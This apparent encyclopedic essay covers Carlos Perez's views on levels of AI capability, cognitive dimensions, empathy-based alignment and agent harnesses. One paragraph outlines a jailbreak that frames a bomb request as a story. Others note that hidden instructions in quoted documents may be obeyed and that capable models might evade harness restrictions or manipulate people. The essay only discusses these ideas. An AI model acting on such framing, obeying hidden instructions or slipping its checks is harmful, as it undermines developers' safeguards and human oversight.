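His first scale, from about 2017, ranked systems by their design. Feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, came at the bottom. Networks with memory came next, followed by more elaborate designs. A new design can upset such a ranking. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, dropped the step-by-step memory of earlier language networks and still did better, so it is hard to say where they belong on the scale.

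By February 2019 Perez had replaced this scale with one of about six levels based on kinds of thinking. He said that systems in the middle of the scale still do little counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who recovered would have done so without the drug.

In *The 5 Kinds of Problems where Deep Learning is Applicable* (2019), an article for the Experfy website, Perez put deep learning at Level Two. He thought this was enough for a lot of valuable work, including predicting how proteins fold and imitating human movement, which he called "low hanging fruit". He thought AGI would need cognitive abilities nobody had invented yet.

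In 2023 Perez gave GPT-4 the text of his essay on the levels and asked which one it had reached. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that its answer was a level near the middle, as he had expected.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4 could introspect. With six levels, a random guess would land on one of the two middle ones a third of the time. GPT-4 had also been given the definitions, and matching them to what people had written about earlier language models is mostly reading comprehension. When Perez gave it only a link to the essay, it got roughly the first two levels right and made up the rest. A better test would be to give the full essay to a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and see whether it placed itself lower.

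Google DeepMind published its own scale, "Levels of AGI", later in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rank systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do, not by how they work inside. They put ChatGPT at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", because it matched skilled adults at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. Anyone can challenge that placement by testing the model on more tasks, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that DeepMind described what a suitable set of tests would need but did not supply one.

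### More computing power or new abilities?

In 2017 Perez had suggested that AGI might be one accidental discovery away. In the Experfy article he attacked the belief that reaching AGI would take massive computation.

One of the ideas he criticized was AIXI, AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count most. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will finish.

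Perez called this kind of unlimited rationality a fantasy. But Hutter offers AIXI as an ideal for practical systems to approximate, so the fact that nobody can build it is a weak objection.

Perez also dismissed the hope that unsupervised learning, or meta-learning (learning how to learn), could build intelligence from nothing. He argued that evolution developed skills one after another in response to particular environments, and that engineers should look for similar stepping stones for each kind of problem.

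I think this part has aged badly. Perez expected different problems to need different base skills, but predicting the next word has turned out to work for a great many of them. He could reply that this skill is itself a stepping stone, and that a huge library of human writing can't be called "nothing".

### Three dimensions of cognition

Perez divides intelligence into computational, autonomous and social dimensions, and he bases his case against pure computation on this division. He illustrated the dimensions with a graph from a 2017 research paper and concluded from the graph that AI systems were strong in computation and weak in the other two.

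Perez thought the graph's one mistake was putting people above AlphaGo in computational intelligence, although AlphaGo was better at Go. He compared this to ranking a person above a pocket calculator at long division. Whether he is right depends on whether the axis measures skill at one task or across many. DeepMind's levels avoid this problem by rating narrow and general systems separately.

Perez also connected his dimensions to the theory of multiple intelligences, which the psychologist Howard Gardner developed around 1980. According to this theory, people have several distinct abilities, such as musical and spatial intelligence, for handling different kinds of information. Perez sorted these abilities as follows.

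| Dimension | What it covers | Intelligences Perez placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Making decisions | Spatial, logical |
| Autonomous | Adapting, as living things do | Bodily, naturalistic, musical, interpersonal |
| Social | Dealing with others through language, conventions and culture | Verbal, intrapersonal |

Gardner responded in 2019 on the Multiple Intelligences Oasis website with *Comment on "Three Cognitive Dimensions for Tracking Deep Learning Progress"*. He applauded the effort and hoped other researchers would join it, but he would have put language and music under computation. Two of the other entries, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence, seem to be swapped. Interpersonal intelligence is the understanding of other people, so one would expect it under "social", while intrapersonal intelligence is the understanding of oneself. Gardner does not comment on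 this.

Gardner's more serious doubt was that Perez might be confusing what a system does with how it does it. Gardner compared the computational dimension to manipulating symbols and the autonomous dimension to learning by neural networks. But neural networks can also make decisions, and systems without neural networks can adapt. A chess program might choose the same move by searching through possible continuations or by running a neural network.

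Gardner asked how anyone would tell which of the three was at work in a given case. Without an answer, the dimensions are a useful reminder of what AI systems may lack, but nobody can use them to measure progress.

### Alignment in the early books

Both books Perez wrote in 2017 end with a chapter called "Human Compatible AI". According to the contents lists on Gumroad, the chapter has the same six sections in each book, including ones on safe jobs, responsibility for decisions, regulation and "provably beneficial" AI. In *Artificial Intuition*, Perez gives about six pages to jobs, three to regulation and two to responsibility.

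The headings show which topics he thought his readers should consider, but not his views on them. An author could write three pages on regulation to argue for more of it or to warn against it.

The phrase "provably beneficial" comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed building machines whose only goal is to satisfy people's preferences and which start out unsure what those preferences are. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10 to its owner. Going ahead is worth +5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner knows which it is and can veto the plan, asking first is worth +10 on average, because the owner will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to accept correction. This works only if the robot's goal is to serve the owner's interests, and engineers don't yet know how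 to guarantee that.

### *Artificial Empathy*

Perez's main work on alignment is *Artificial Empathy*, subtitled *A Roadmap for Human Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. The book was still in progress when he appeared on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, though readers could already download it.

If "empathy" means the same here as in BRIK64's account of QPT, Perez wants machines that can model other people's minds. This might help with alignment because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks an assistant to clear tomorrow's calendar because she is ill probably wants it to cancel her meetings but keep the reminder about her medicine. No programmer could list every such exception in advance, but a system with a good model of her could work out what she meant.

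But understanding people's feelings is different from caring about them. A con artist may understand a lonely victim better than her family does, and use that to take her money. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on understanding and displaying emotion while overlooking feeling itself, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose making AI systems artificially vulnerable, so that the systems have something like feelings of their own. This would bring its own risks, since a machine with something to lose might also protect itself at people's expense.

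The slow empathy in QPT is a partial answer, because moral deliberation involves more than reading a face. But a person can work out what is right and still not do it. I think empathy in his sense would reduce the harm AI systems do through misunderstanding. It would do little to prevent harm from a system that understands people well but has other aims, and could make such a system better at manipulating them.

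### Safeguards, risk and regulation

In the Experfy article, Perez discussed a practical safety question at Waymo, which was training self-driving cars partly by having them imitate human drivers. He thought imitation made a car's behaviour more natural, which matters to the pedestrians and cyclists who share the road with it. He added that imitation had limits and that engineers needed other techniques to make up for them.

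Rutt also asked him about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers have tried to block. A user might ask the model to imagine an FBI agent explaining to a junior colleague how a terrorist would build a bomb. Perez said he was not keen on jailbreaking, but that it works because a text can contain both a statement and a statement about that statement, so a user can hide a forbidden request inside a story.

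Perez uses the same feature for harmless purposes. He puts a document between rows of quotation marks and tells GPT-4 to read it without acting on it yet. Rutt replied that everything still goes into the same context window, the text that the model takes in at once. Rutt was right to be cautious, because the model usually follows the quotation-mark convention but may still obey instructions hidden in the document.

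Perez takes no position on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or regulation in either the interview or the 2019 article. When Rutt complained on The Jim Rutt Show that OpenAI had become about the most closed company in AI, Perez changed the subject, so his view of open models is also unclear from that conversation. He is not known to have answered any of these questions in an essay or post from 2025 or 2026.

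### The exchange with Gary Marcus

On 4 June 2026 Perez discussed agent harnesses with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on deep learning alone. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory, rules and checks so that it can carry out tasks.

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a fault in its website. The harness, which is ordinary code, sends the model a description of the fault, the relevant files and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to edit one of the files. The harness checks that the model has permission, makes the edit, runs tests and sends back the results. This continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

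Perez argued that "intuition machines" are unpredictable and so need managing, as institutions manage people. He thought harnesses and language supply the necessary order. Marcus replied that harnesses are built from the symbolic methods he had recommended for years, which are explicit rules and procedures like those of classical AI.

Perez's point is sound as far as it goes, because good checks can make an unreliable model much more useful. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 12% of the time. If a check catches nine out of ten mistakes, never rejects correct work and makes the model try again whenever it catches one, the success rate rises to about 80%.

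The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the check works equally well throughout. Real checks are weakest where nobody knows what a correct answer looks like. The comparison with institutions is also limited when applied to alignment. Requiring two signatures on large payments makes theft from a bank harder without making its staff honest. Similarly, a harness can restrict what a model does without changing its aims, and a capable model might find a way around the restrictions.

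Marcus is right that permission rules and tests are symbolic. His reply shows that useful agents combine neural networks with explicit rules, and that these rules are important. It does not show that deep learning failed, since the neural network still determines what the agent tries, or that the particular combinations he favoured would have worked better. Almost all software contains explicit rules, including the software that trains neural networks, so counting any ordinary code as evidence for his view would make that view almost impossible to refute.

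The two men's views are closer than the exchange suggests. In 2017 Perez assigned logic to classical AI and intuition to deep learning, and wrote about coordinating them. By that division, the explicit rules in a harness are the logical part. The plain-English instructions in many harnesses are harder to classify, because words are symbols but the model learned from data how to respond to them.

Researchers could settle some of what remains by testing a better model in the same harness, then a better harness around the same model, and comparing how much each change improves the results.
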